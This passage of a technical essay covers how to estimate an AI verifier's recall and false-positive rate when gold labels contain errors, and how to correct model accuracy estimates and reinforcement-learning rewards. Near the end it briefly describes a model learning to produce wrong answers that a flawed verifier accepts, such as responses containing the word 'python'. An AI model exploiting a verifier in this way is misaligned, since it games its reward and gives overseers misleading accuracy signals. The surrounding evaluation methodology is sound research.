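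That reply seems right to me as a description of the evidence, but it doesn't help someone who has to decide today. The bounds can help with some decisions. Up to sampling error, they settle the question for a team that needs a false-positive rate below 5%, and for one that needs a rate below 0.5%. With the same 400 wrong labels, recall is between 91.2% and 95.2%, which is precise enough for most purposes. The bounds also show that the verifier's recall is lower than the gold labels' 97%, however the errors overlap. A four-point range is narrow compared with what a team would know without cross-tabulating verdicts and labels. From the base rate and the share of accepted responses alone, f could be anywhere from 0% to 96%.

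The formula for the width also shows that re-checking would help most where the verifier and the labels disagree. If an infallible adjudicator re-checks the 384 accepted, gold-incorrect responses and finds that 285 are correct, the verifier must have shared 15 of the labels' 300 false rejections, and the range for f narrows to between 0.99% and 1.99%. If the adjudicator also re-checks the 584 rejected, gold-correct responses and finds that 99 are incorrect, the verifier shared only one of the labels' 100 false acceptances, and f is 1.00%. Re-checking only the disagreements is enough here because the known values of α and β determine how many label errors remain among the agreements, without assuming independence. However, an error of half a percentage point in α moves the estimated false-positive rate by about half a percentage point.

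## Bayesian analysis with uncertain gold-label error rates

A Bayesian analysis assigns a probability to each false-positive rate that fits an audit, whereas bounds only show which rates fit. The analyst starts with a prior distribution, which gives the probability of every value of π, r, f, α and β before anyone looks at the counts. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the counts to give a posterior distribution. The four counts can't determine all five unknowns, so the prior has to supply the remaining information.

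### Priors on all five unknowns

*Bayesian Estimation of Disease Prevalence and the Parameters of Diagnostic Tests* (Joseph, Gyorkos and Coupal, 1995) introduced this treatment for two imperfect tests. The data came from 162 Cambodian refugees who arrived in Montreal in 1982 and 1983 and were tested for Strongyloides, a parasitic worm. A stool examination was positive for 25% of them and a blood test for 77%. Older methods would require an analyst to fix two of the five unknowns at exact values. Joseph and colleagues object that the choice of which two is often arbitrary.

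They instead gave each unknown a beta distribution, which belongs to a family of curves between 0 and 1. Beta(1, 1) is flat, and beta(u, v) carries about as much information as a sample of u + v people of whom u tested positive. They used beta(71.25, 3.75) for the stool examination's specificity, equivalent to a sample of 75 people, and beta(4.1, 1.76) for the blood test's specificity, equivalent to a sample of about six.

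The counts follow a multinomial distribution, whose cell probabilities come from the same formulas as before. To get the posterior, Joseph and colleagues used the Gibbs sampler, which alternates between two kinds of random draw. For a verifier audit the steps are:

1. Given current values of the five rates, draw how many responses in each cell are truly correct. An accepted, gold-incorrect response is correct with probability πrβ / [πrβ + (1 − π)f(1 − α)]. At the worked audit's true rates this is 0.742, so the draw for that cell of 384 would be about 285.
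2. Given those numbers, draw each rate from a beta distribution. For r, add the number of correct responses that the verifier accepted to the prior's u, and the number it rejected to the prior's v.

Joseph and colleagues ran 20,500 rounds and dropped the first 500. The values of each rate in the remaining rounds approximate its posterior.

| | Prior median (95% range) | Posterior median (95% range) |
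|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 50% (3% to 98%) | 76% (52% to 91%) |
| Stool examination, sensitivity | 24% (7% to 47%) | 31% (22% to 44%) |
| Stool examination, specificity | 95% (89% to 99%) | 96% (91% to 99%) |
| Blood test, sensitivity | 81% (63% to 92%) | 89% (80% to 95%) |
| Blood test, specificity | 72% (31% to 96%) | 67% (36% to 95%) |

The estimate of the blood test's specificity hardly changed, because only about 39 of the 162 people were likely to be uninfected. An audit late in training likewise gives little information about a verifier's false-positive rate, because few responses are incorrect by then.

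### Drawing β and correcting the table

When the errors are independent and a team has adjudicated some responses, a simpler procedure gives almost the same answer. Suppose adjudicators re-labelled 1,000 truly correct responses from a comparable batch and found that the gold labels had rejected 30. The matching distribution for β is beta(30, 970), whose 95% range is 2.0% to 4.1%. The team then repeats these steps several thousand times:

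1. Draw a value of β from beta(30, 970).
2. Correct the audit's four counts with that value, keeping α at 1%.
3. Discard the draw if the corrected false-positive rate is negative, which happens when β is above 4.0%.

Step 3 removes about 4% of the draws. The middle 95% of the remaining draws give a false-positive rate between 0.1% and 1.9%, with a median of 1.1%. Epidemiologists call this kind of procedure probabilistic bias analysis, and *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* (2020) describes it as "Bayesian-like".

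These draws ignore sampling variation in the audit. Redrawing the four counts each time raises the upper end of the interval only from 1.9% to 2.0%, so nearly all the uncertainty comes from β. Increasing the audit from 20,000 to two million responses would give an interval of 0.1% to 1.9%. Keeping the audit at 20,000 but adjudicating ten times as many responses would give 0.5% to 1.5%.

A team should report the share of draws it discards, because a high share can mean that the adjudicated sample and the audit contradict each other. For example, if the adjudicators had found 50 errors in the 1,000, about 93% of the draws would be impossible. Nearly nine in ten of the remaining draws would have a false-positive rate below 0.5%, so the verifier would look excellent to a reader who didn't know how many draws were discarded. The contradiction would probably arise because the labels' errors differ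 between the two batches or because the verifier makes some of the same errors.

### What the posterior does with unlimited data

Here the prior matters however much data accumulate, because the posterior does not narrow towards one value as it does in most statistical problems. According to *On Limiting Distribution of Quasi-Posteriors under Partial Identification* (2016), the data only locate the region of possible values, and the prior determines the distribution within it. In the worked audit, under independence, the counts rule out any β above 4.0%, and all values below that fit them equally well. So however large the audit, the posterior for β is essentially the prior with everything above 4.0% cut off. The table shows the resulting false-positive rate, whose true value is 1%, for an audit of unlimited size.

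| Prior for β | Worth | 95% range of the prior | 95% range for the false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| beta(1, 1), flat | 2 responses | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.1% to 3.7% |
| beta(6, 194) | 200 responses | 1.1% to 5.8% | 0.1% to 2.8% |
| beta(30, 970) | 1,000 responses | 2.0% to 4.1% | 0.1% to 1.9% |
| beta(300, 9,700) | 10,000 responses | 2.7% to 3.3% | 0.7% to 1.3% |
| beta(1, 999), labels nearly perfect | 1,000 responses | 0.0% to 0.4% | 3.4% to 3.8% |

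The last row has the narrowest range in the table but misses the true rate by more than two points. Assuming that expert gold labels are wrong about once in a thousand leads to a result like this, and a larger audit won't correct it. The second row is useful for a team that doubts whether last month's 1,000 adjudicated responses resemble this month's. The team can keep the 3% estimate but count those responses as only 200.

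Joseph and colleagues found the same effect in the refugee data. With the blood test alone and their full priors, the 95% range for prevalence was 23% to 99%. When they fixed the test's sensitivity and specificity at exactly 80% and 70%, the same data gave a range of 78% to 99%.

Gustafson (2005), in *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information*, asks whether an analyst should always change a model to make it identifiable. Analysts usually do this by adding a doubtful assumption, but they could instead keep the realistic model and use a rough prior. Identifiability also comes in degrees. For Hui and Walter's two-population design with 2,000 subjects, Gustafson calculated a typical error in the estimated prevalence of about 12 points when the two populations' prevalences were 10 points apart, and about half that when they were 20 points apart. In the examples,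 similar prevalences increased the error more than wrongly assuming independence did. That ranking probably doesn't hold for a large verifier audit, where sampling error is small.

### Priors on shared errors

Dendukuri and Joseph (2001), in *Bayesian Approaches to Modeling the Conditional Dependence Between Multiple Diagnostic Tests*, extended the method to tests that err together. They added priors for Vacek's two covariances, c₁ and c₀, which makes seven unknowns. In audit notation, each has a feasible range that depends on the accuracy of the verifier and the labels:

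0 ≤ c₁ ≤ min(r, 1 − β) − r(1 − β)

0 ≤ c₀ ≤ min(f, α) − fα

Dendukuri and Joseph set the lower limits at zero because positive dependence is more common. They had no information about the covariances, so they gave both a uniform prior over the feasible range. The median prevalence among the refugees rose from 76% to 85%, and the blood test's sensitivity fell from 89% to 83%. The prevalence was 77% with both covariances fixed at zero and 91% with both fixed at their maximum.

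They advise using informative priors for at least as many unknowns as a non-Bayesian analysis would have to fix, four in this case. They also report Neath and Samaniego's finding that, for a single test, many priors lead to a posterior mean closer to the truth than the prior mean, but some lead to one farther from it, even with unlimited data.

A uniform prior on the covariances is a strong assumption in a verifier audit. Suppose β = 3% and α = 1% are known exactly, the audit sample is unlimited, and r and f have flat priors. A uniform prior on c₁ and c₀ then implies that, on average, the verifier repeats about half of the labels' errors.

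| Prior on the covariances | Mean false-positive rate | 95% range | Probability that the rate is below 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both zero (independent errors) | 1.0% | exactly 1.0% | 100% |
| beta(1, 9), stretched over the feasible range | 1.4% | 1.0% to 2.1% | 96% |
| Uniform over the feasible range | 3.0% | 1.4% to 4.5% | about 17% |

If the errors are independent, the uniform prior's 95% range misses the true rate of 1% in almost every large audit. Gustafson (2011), in *On the Behaviour of Bayesian Credible Intervals in Partially Identified Models*, warns that interval estimates behave differently when the data fit a set of values rather than a single value. *Parameter Restrictions for the Sake of Identification* describes a more moderate approach, which puts a prior centred on zero on the size of the violation of the assumption, so that large violations are unlikely. The beta(1, 9) prior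 is a one-sided version of this. It suits a rule-based checker audited by careful people better than it suits one language-model judge audited against another.

Leaving a covariance out of the model amounts to a prior that it is exactly zero. Lewis and Torgerson work through an example with 200 subjects and three tests, in which 44% of results were positive on average. They estimated prevalence at 36.2% when the model included one covariance term, for two of the tests among infected subjects, and at 18.3% when it did not.

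### A grid, and the point where the decision changes

Few teams can defend a single prior on shared errors, so it helps to show results for a range of assumptions. The next table does this using the worked audit's counts with α = 1%. Each column assumes that the verifier repeats a different share of the labels' errors.

| β | Independent errors | Verifier repeats 25% | Repeats 50% | Repeats 75% |
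|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.96% | 2.6% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| 3% | 1.00% | 1.8% | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 4% | 0.00% | 1.1% | 2.3% | 3.6% |

Suppose the team will use the verifier only if its false-positive rate is below 2%. With β = 3%, the decision changes when the verifier repeats 116 of the labels' 400 errors, or 29%. With β = 4% it changes at 43%, and with β = 2% at 5%, barely more than the overlap expected by chance. The team therefore needs to judge only whether the overlap is likely to exceed these figures. For two language-model judges it probably does, since at the average error correlation that Kohli measured, each would repeat about 45% of the other's errors. For a symbolic checker and a human annotator, an overlap of 29% would be surprising. Re-checking the 384 responses that the verifier accepted and the gold labels marked incorrect would help show whether the overlap is high enough to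 change the decision. With β = 3%, about 99 of them are truly incorrect if the errors are independent, and about 171 if the verifier repeats 29% of each kind of label error.

Joseph and colleagues consider a plain sensitivity analysis unsatisfactory because it doesn't show how to combine the different results into one estimate. A prior over the grid combines them, but the probability of meeting the 2% target was 96% under one prior on shared errors and 17% under another. Gustafson's *Bayesian inference in partially identified models* examines how much a distribution over the possible values helps with decisions. For a verifier, the distribution seems worth having only if the team can explain where it came from, and the grid should appear beside it. When experts disagree, the analysis can also be run separately for each view. Dendukuri and Joseph did this for the blood test's specificity.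 A pessimistic prior of 35% to 70% gave a prevalence between 53% and 99%, while an optimistic prior of 70% to 100% gave one between 76% and 99%.

### Comparing the prior with the posterior

Setting the prior beside the posterior gives a rough idea of which unknowns the audit informed. For the worked audit, with independent errors, α fixed at 1% and flat priors on π, r and f:

| | 95% range of the prior | 95% range of the posterior |
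|---|---|---|
| Base rate, π | 2.5% to 97.5% | 49.1% to 50.9% |
| Recall, r | 2.5% to 97.5% | 94.5% to 95.5% |
| False-positive rate, f | 2.5% to 97.5% | 0.1% to 2.0% |
| Gold false-rejection rate, β | 2.0% to 4.1% | 2.0% to 3.9% |

The team learned almost nothing about β from the audit. *How to think about “identifiability” in Bayesian inference?* (2014) gives the extreme case, a parameter whose prior and posterior are both beta(2, 2) because the data contain no information about it.

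Comparing a posterior with its prior can mislead in both directions, as *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022) notes. The two can differ even though the parameter isn't identifiable. For example, the range for the false-positive rate in the table narrowed greatly, but where it falls within the 0% to 3.8% that the counts allow depends on the prior for β. Conversely, an identifiable parameter's posterior can look like its prior if the prior was already accurate. A more informative check is to change the prior and see whether the posterior changes with it. When Joseph and colleagues widened every prior range for the tests by 10 points, the range for prevalence went from 52%–91% to 41%–91%. The lower end fell because a specificity can't exceed 100%, so widening its range also lowered its mean, and a lower specificity implies more false positives.

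### Where published priors came from

Joseph and colleagues obtained their ranges from a panel at the McGill Centre for Tropical Diseases, which drew on published studies and clinical opinion. For each range, they chose a beta distribution with its mean at the centre of the range and a standard deviation of a quarter of the range's width. They also had a physical reason to expect the stool examination to have high specificity, because a technician reports a positive only after seeing the parasite under a microscope, which makes false positives rare. A comparable argument for a verifier might be that a formal proof checker can't accept an invalid proof, although it can accept a valid proof of a wrongly translated problem.

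Ausvet's calculators build a beta prior from an expert's most likely value and a 5% or 95% limit. Ausvet recommends a flat prior when there is no information. For the specificity of two tests, Lewis and Torgerson used a beta(9, 1) prior, which has a mean of 90% and a 95% range of about 66% to 99.7%. They say it is essential that such a choice can be robustly justified and is not an arbitrary guess.

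Earlier measurements are a stronger basis for priors than opinion. Calvo-Urbano, Léger and colleagues (2023), in *Sensitivity and specificity of human point-of-care circulating cathodic antigen (POC-CCA) test*, evaluated a urine test for schistosomiasis in 195 farm animals in Senegal. They took their priors for prevalence from an earlier study of slaughtered animals in the same areas, which found about 80% of cattle infected. They used moderately informative priors for a composite reference made of three other tests and flat priors for the test under evaluation, then repeated the analysis with more diffuse priors. A verifier audit could similarly base its priors for α and β on adjudicated responses and use flat priors for r and f, so that expectations about the verifier don't influence the estimate.

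The weakest way to justify a prior is to take it from the data being analyzed. Pereira, Louzada and colleagues (2012), in *A General Latent Class Model for Performance Evaluation of Diagnostic Tests*, studied six tests for Chagas disease in 90 blood donors. They fitted a simpler model with flat priors, then used its estimates to set the priors for the full model on the same donors. This counts the same evidence twice and tends to make the final ranges too narrow. For two of the tests used together, both from one laboratory's kit, they report a false-negative rate of 0.0002%. Ninety donors can't support that figure directly, because even if all 90 were infected and none were missed, rates up to about 3% would still be plausible. The figure must come largely from the assumption that the two tests err independently.

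Dendukuri and Joseph describe the posterior as a coherent update of the prior, but add that "any extrapolation to the truth involves a leap of faith."

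## Using the estimated rates to report model accuracy and to correct rewards in training

Teams mostly measure a verifier's recall and false-positive rate for use in other calculations, such as estimating a model's accuracy from the share of its answers the verifier accepts, or correcting the reward each response earns in training. Errors in the gold labels affect both, but they do far more harm to the accuracy estimate.

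### Correcting a model's pass rate

Applied to a verifier, the Rogan–Gladen formula is

accuracy = (pass rate − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, which applies it to benchmarks graded by a language model, assumes that annotators either never disagree or settle disagreements by a fixed rule, and treats the resulting label as the truth. Chen and colleagues also treat the human label as the truth, and assume that the responses that get one are chosen at random. Neither method includes β or α.

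Suppose a model is right on 10% of a hard benchmark, and the verifier from the worked audit grades it. The pass rate is 0.10 × 95% + 0.90 × 1% = 10.4%, and correcting it with the true recall r and false-positive rate f gives 10%. A team that assumed its gold labels were perfect would have measured a recall of 94.0% and a false-positive rate of 3.8%. With those figures the formula gives 7.4%, which is 2.6 points below the true accuracy, while the uncorrected pass rate was only 0.4 points above it.

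If the model is right 2% of the time, the pass rate is 2.9%. That is below the measured false-positive rate, so the formula gives an estimated accuracy of −1.0%.

| True accuracy | Raw pass rate | Corrected with the true r and f | Corrected with the apparent r and f |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.9% | 2% | −1.0% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 10% | 7.4% |
| 50% | 48.0% | 50% | 49.0% |
| 90% | 85.6% | 90% | 90.7% |

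The confidence interval does not reveal the problem. With 20,000 graded answers and the 20,000-response audit as the calibration set, the paper's interval for the second model is about 6.7% to 8.0%. For the first model, the whole interval lies below zero. The paper truncates values to between 0 and 1, so the reported interval would be 0% to 0%.

The paper proves that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity, the correction reduces bias once the calibration set is large enough. It also recommends this formula over the alternatives because it stays unbiased when the calibration responses differ from the benchmark responses. Both results require correct labels. A verifier's true r and f can stay the same on an easier or harder set, but its apparent r and f change with the share of correct responses, which here was 50% in the audit set and 10% in the benchmark. Calibrating on a set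 that was also 10% correct would give an apparent r of 87.0%, an apparent f of 1.3%, and an estimated accuracy of 10.6%, which is exactly the share of the model's answers that would have a gold label of "correct".

The remedy is to correct r and f for label errors before using them. The uncertainty in the corrected rates then carries over to the accuracy computed from them. With β estimated from 1,000 adjudicated responses, f was between 0.1% and 2.0%, so the accuracy is between 10.9% (at the lowest f) and 9.0% (at the highest). Without the assumption that errors are independent, the bounds on the verifier's rates allow an accuracy anywhere from 6.4% to 10.1%.

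Label errors can also break a formal guarantee. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a test that certifies a model if its failure rate is below a chosen limit. The test estimates a judge's error rates from a small human-labelled set, treating those labels as ground truth. It is designed to wrongly certify a model at the limit no more than a set share of the time, such as 5%. If the limit is a 5% failure rate, the verifier in the worked example should reject 9.7% of the responses from a model exactly at the limit, but the apparent error rates predict 10.5%, so the model looks better than it is. With 20,000 audited responses and 20,000 further verdicts, that model would pass the test about 80% of the time instead of at most 5%.

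*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the judge's two error rates together, keeping each error rate inside a 75% credible interval from the human labels. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with the unstratified alternatives. The paper warns that a wrong interval biases the result, but it calls its label source an oracle, which assumes the labels are correct. With the labels from the worked audit, the interval for f would be 3.6% to 4.0%, and more labels of the same quality would narrow it around the wrong value.

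### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) corrects the pass rate without estimating r and f. A team collects verdicts on many responses and human labels on a few. It measures how far the average verdict exceeds the average human label on those few, then subtracts that gap from the pass rate on the rest. Chen and colleagues show that the result is unbiased at any sample size if the human labels are correct.

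For the model that is right 10% of the time, with perfect labels the gap would be 0.4 points and PPI would return 10.4% − 0.4% = 10%. In the worked audit's gold labels, 10.6% of the responses would be marked correct, so the gap is −0.2 points and PPI returns 10.6%. The PPI estimate contains the labels' errors but doesn't magnify them. At a true accuracy of 2% it is 2.9%, and at 90% it is 87.4%. A team that knows β and α can then apply the Rogan–Gladen formula to the PPI estimate, which for the 10% model gives (10.6% − 1%)/0.96 = 10%.

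PPI needs human labels on the model's own responses. If the team instead takes the gap from the 50%-correct audit set, PPI estimates 12.4% with perfect labels, while the Rogan–Gladen formula gives exactly 10%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* identifies this weakness. With the actual gold labels, however, PPI gives 11.4% and Rogan–Gladen gives 7.4%, so PPI is closer to the correct 10%.

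A variant called PPI++ multiplies the contribution of the verdicts by a number λ:

accuracy = average human label + λ × (pass rate on the unlabelled responses − pass rate on the labelled ones)

At λ = 0 the verdicts have no effect on the estimate, and λ = 1 gives ordinary PPI. The best λ depends on how well the verdicts predict the labels. For yes-or-no labels, using the best λ makes the method equivalent, in large samples, to the double sampling described earlier. The method estimates the average human label whatever λ is.

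With 500 labelled responses from the 10% model, 20,000 verdicts and no label errors, the standard error of the accuracy estimate is 1.34 points from the human labels alone, 0.60 with Rogan–Gladen and 0.57 with PPI. The 0.6-point bias from errors in the gold labels would be about one standard error with either method, and with more data it would be the larger source of error.

### Do the verdicts save any labels?

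Choi and colleagues compared estimating a model's accuracy by labelling random responses directly with using the human labels to calibrate a judge and then inverting its error rates. Eight models each judged the answers of the other seven, giving 56 pairs. For equally precise estimates, calibrating the judge took fewer labels in only 6 of the 56 pairs on MMLU-Pro and in none on MMMU-Pro.

The comparison favours the judges because it assumes unlimited free verdicts, the best possible split of labels between correct and incorrect answers, and no effort to find enough of each. The best pair, GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B, cut the number of labels by a factor of 1.45. Claude Sonnet 5 agreed with the answer key on 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet calibrating it would take four times as many labels as direct labelling. When Choi and colleagues included the price of running the judge, the six favourable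 pairs saved money only if a human label cost more than a threshold, which ranged from about $0.09 to $21.55 across the pairs.

This result has two limits. First, the judges saw the question, the options and the chosen answer, but not the key, and a checker that has the key can do much better. By the same formula, the verifier in the worked audit would cut the number of labels needed by a factor of 6.4 for a model that is right 10% of the time. Second, the result applies to inverting error rates, which ignores the direct evidence about the model in the human labels. As a judge on MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.5 had a J of only 0.442. For a model that is right half the time, inverting GPT-5.5's error rates would take 3.7 times as many labels as direct labelling, while PPI++ would take about a fifth fewer than direct labelling.

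### Comparing two models

Label errors distort the accuracy gap between two models less than they distort either model's accuracy. If the team corrects both pass rates with the same apparent rates, the constant part of the error cancels in the gap. For example, true accuracies of 10% and 2% become estimates of 7.4% and −1.0%, a gap of 8.3 points instead of 8.

Sharing one calibration between models creates a different problem, because the judge may separate right from wrong better for one model than for the other. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the resulting bias grows in proportion to 1/J. In a simulation where the true gap was 5 points and J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction did worse than the raw pass rates. On MMLU-Pro biology questions, one judge had a J of 0.09 on the answers of Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on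 those of Qwen 2.5 7B. In the worst case on real data, the shared correction ranked the better model lower, and its interval excluded the true gap. Fiedler therefore advises measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference.

That diagnostic also assumes the labels are correct. Measured against the worked audit's gold labels, a verifier whose true J is always 0.94 has an apparent J of 0.90 on a model that is right 50% of the time and 0.74 on one that is right 90% of the time. Errors in the gold labels cause the whole difference, though it could be mistaken for instability in the verifier.

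### Correcting the rewards

In training, the verdict is the reward, so correct responses receive an average reward of r and incorrect ones an average of f. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes two corrections. Both assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether the response is correct.

The backward correction replaces the verdict V with (V − f)/(r − f), so it needs both error rates. It is the Rogan–Gladen formula applied to one response, and it makes the average reward 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones. The forward correction needs only the recall. It weights an accepted response by 1 − r and a rejected one by −r, so the average weight is 0 for correct responses and −J for incorrect ones. Lowering the probability of incorrect responses raises the probability of correct ones,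 because the probabilities add up to 1.

| | Accepted | Rejected | Average if correct | Average if incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| Backward, true rates | 1.053 | −0.011 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| Backward, apparent rates | 1.066 | −0.042 | 1.011 | −0.031 |
| Forward, true recall | 0.050 | −0.950 | 0.000 | −0.940 |
| Forward, apparent recall | 0.060 | −0.940 | 0.010 | −0.930 |

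The third row shows what an overstated f does. Writing r′ and f′ for the rates the team uses, the average corrected reward is

(f − f′)/(r′ − f′) + Y × (r − f)/(r′ − f′)

In this example, the first term shifts every response's reward by −0.031, and the second stretches the rewards by 4%. Averaging these rewards over a model's answers gives its corrected accuracy, so the shift is why a 2% accuracy became −1.0%. The shift does almost no harm in training, because adding the same amount to every reward pushes the probability of every response in the same direction, and on average those pushes cancel.

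The stretch acts like a higher learning rate. It matters if the training objective also penalises the model for moving away from its starting point, because it increases the reward's weight relative to that penalty. The stretch could grow during training. If a team re-audited the same verifier at a base rate of 90%, the apparent f would be 21% and the stretch 27%. Learning would reverse only if f′ exceeded r′, which independent label errors can't cause as long as α + β is below 1.

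Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common training algorithm, removes any shift or stretch applied to the rewards. It samples several responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Cai and colleagues point this out, so they insert their corrected values after this step.

They tested the corrections with wrong rates when the true false-positive rate was 10% and the true miss rate was 20%. The backward correction still worked when they understated the rates but did worse when they overstated them, which they attribute to the shrinking denominator. Wrong rates hardly affected the forward correction. Its weight is V − r, so the gap between correct and incorrect responses is J whatever recall the team supplies.

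The forward correction improved average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over plain GRPO, with a rule-based checker and a small language model that re-examined rejected answers to estimate the miss rate. If the exact recall hardly matters, part of that gain may come from replacing GRPO's normalisation. A run with an arbitrary constant in place of r would help to show whether it does.

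### The sign of J

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse what uncorrected verifier errors do under GRPO. Let p be the share of a model's responses to a prompt that are incorrect, σ the standard deviation of the verdicts and η the learning rate. After normalisation, correct responses score J/σ more than incorrect ones on average, and p changes at the rate

dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²

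Every factor except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of change. Incorrect responses become rarer when J is positive and more common when it is negative. When J is zero, the model drifts in no consistent direction. As long as J is positive, errors change how fast the model learns but not where it ends up, though the slowdown can be large. If the verifier never rejects a correct response, p eventually falls in proportion to 1/t². With any constant nonzero miss rate, it falls only as 1/t, because rejections late in training are mostly mistakes.

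Training a small model on Python problems with errors injected into the rewards reproduced the change of direction at J = 0. Real runs stop early, however, so slower learning shows up as lower accuracy. According to Gupta and Joshi, at J = 0.3 the model solved 16.0% of problems when most errors were false rejections and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. They also cite a case the theory doesn't predict, in which Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, although J was 0.4.

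Independent label errors shrink the measured J but keep its sign. Errors shared by the verifier and the gold labels can produce a nonzero measured J even when the true J is 0. Foody's chance-level classifier, for example, had a true J of 0 and a measured J of 0.6. A team that trained on such a verifier would expect the model to learn quickly, but it would not learn at all.

A verifier with a high average J can also accept wrong responses that a model learns to produce. Gupta and Joshi describe an arithmetic task where the verifier accepted any response containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. Few responses would contain the word before training, so an audit then would find a low f and a high J.

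### Answer keys that repeat the model's mistakes

A wrong answer key makes J negative for that question. The verifier rejects every correct answer, so r is 0, and f is the share of wrong answers that match the key. J is only slightly below zero if the model rarely gives the key's answer, and strongly negative if it often does.

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* tests the second case, using a model's wrong answers as the incorrect keys. With half of the keys wrong, the forward correction did about as well as plain GRPO, and both scored more than 3% lower than training on clean keys did on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Zhu and Kang argue that the corrections assume errors occur at random, whereas a wrong key affects every response to its question.

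Knowing the exact error rates would not fix this. Suppose half of the keys are right, with r = 95% and f = 1%, and half are wrong, with r = 0 and f = 30%. If half of the responses to each question are correct, the overall rates are r = 47.5% and f = 15.5%, so J is 0.32, which looks acceptable. Using the true overall recall, the forward correction gives accepted responses a weight of 0.525 and rejected ones −0.475. On a question with a wrong key, correct responses then average −0.475 and incorrect ones −0.175, so training still favours the incorrect ones. The backward correction has the same problem.

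This also explains why the result differs from that of a test in which Cai and colleagues made the miss rate depend on the answer's format. In that test, J was positive for both groups of formats (0.75 and 0.35), and both corrections beat plain GRPO by a wide margin.

A negative J on some questions doesn't necessarily stop learning, because what a model learns on one question carries over to others. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which flipping the rewards on 40% of questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's final accuracy on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. Random keys did more harm than you'd expect from their near-zero J, leaving Zhu and Kang's model 6.7% to 27.8% below where it started. GRPO's normalisation may be part of the reason. If one wrong answer in a group of 16 responses matches the key, it gets a score of 3.9 and the other fifteen get −0.26 each.
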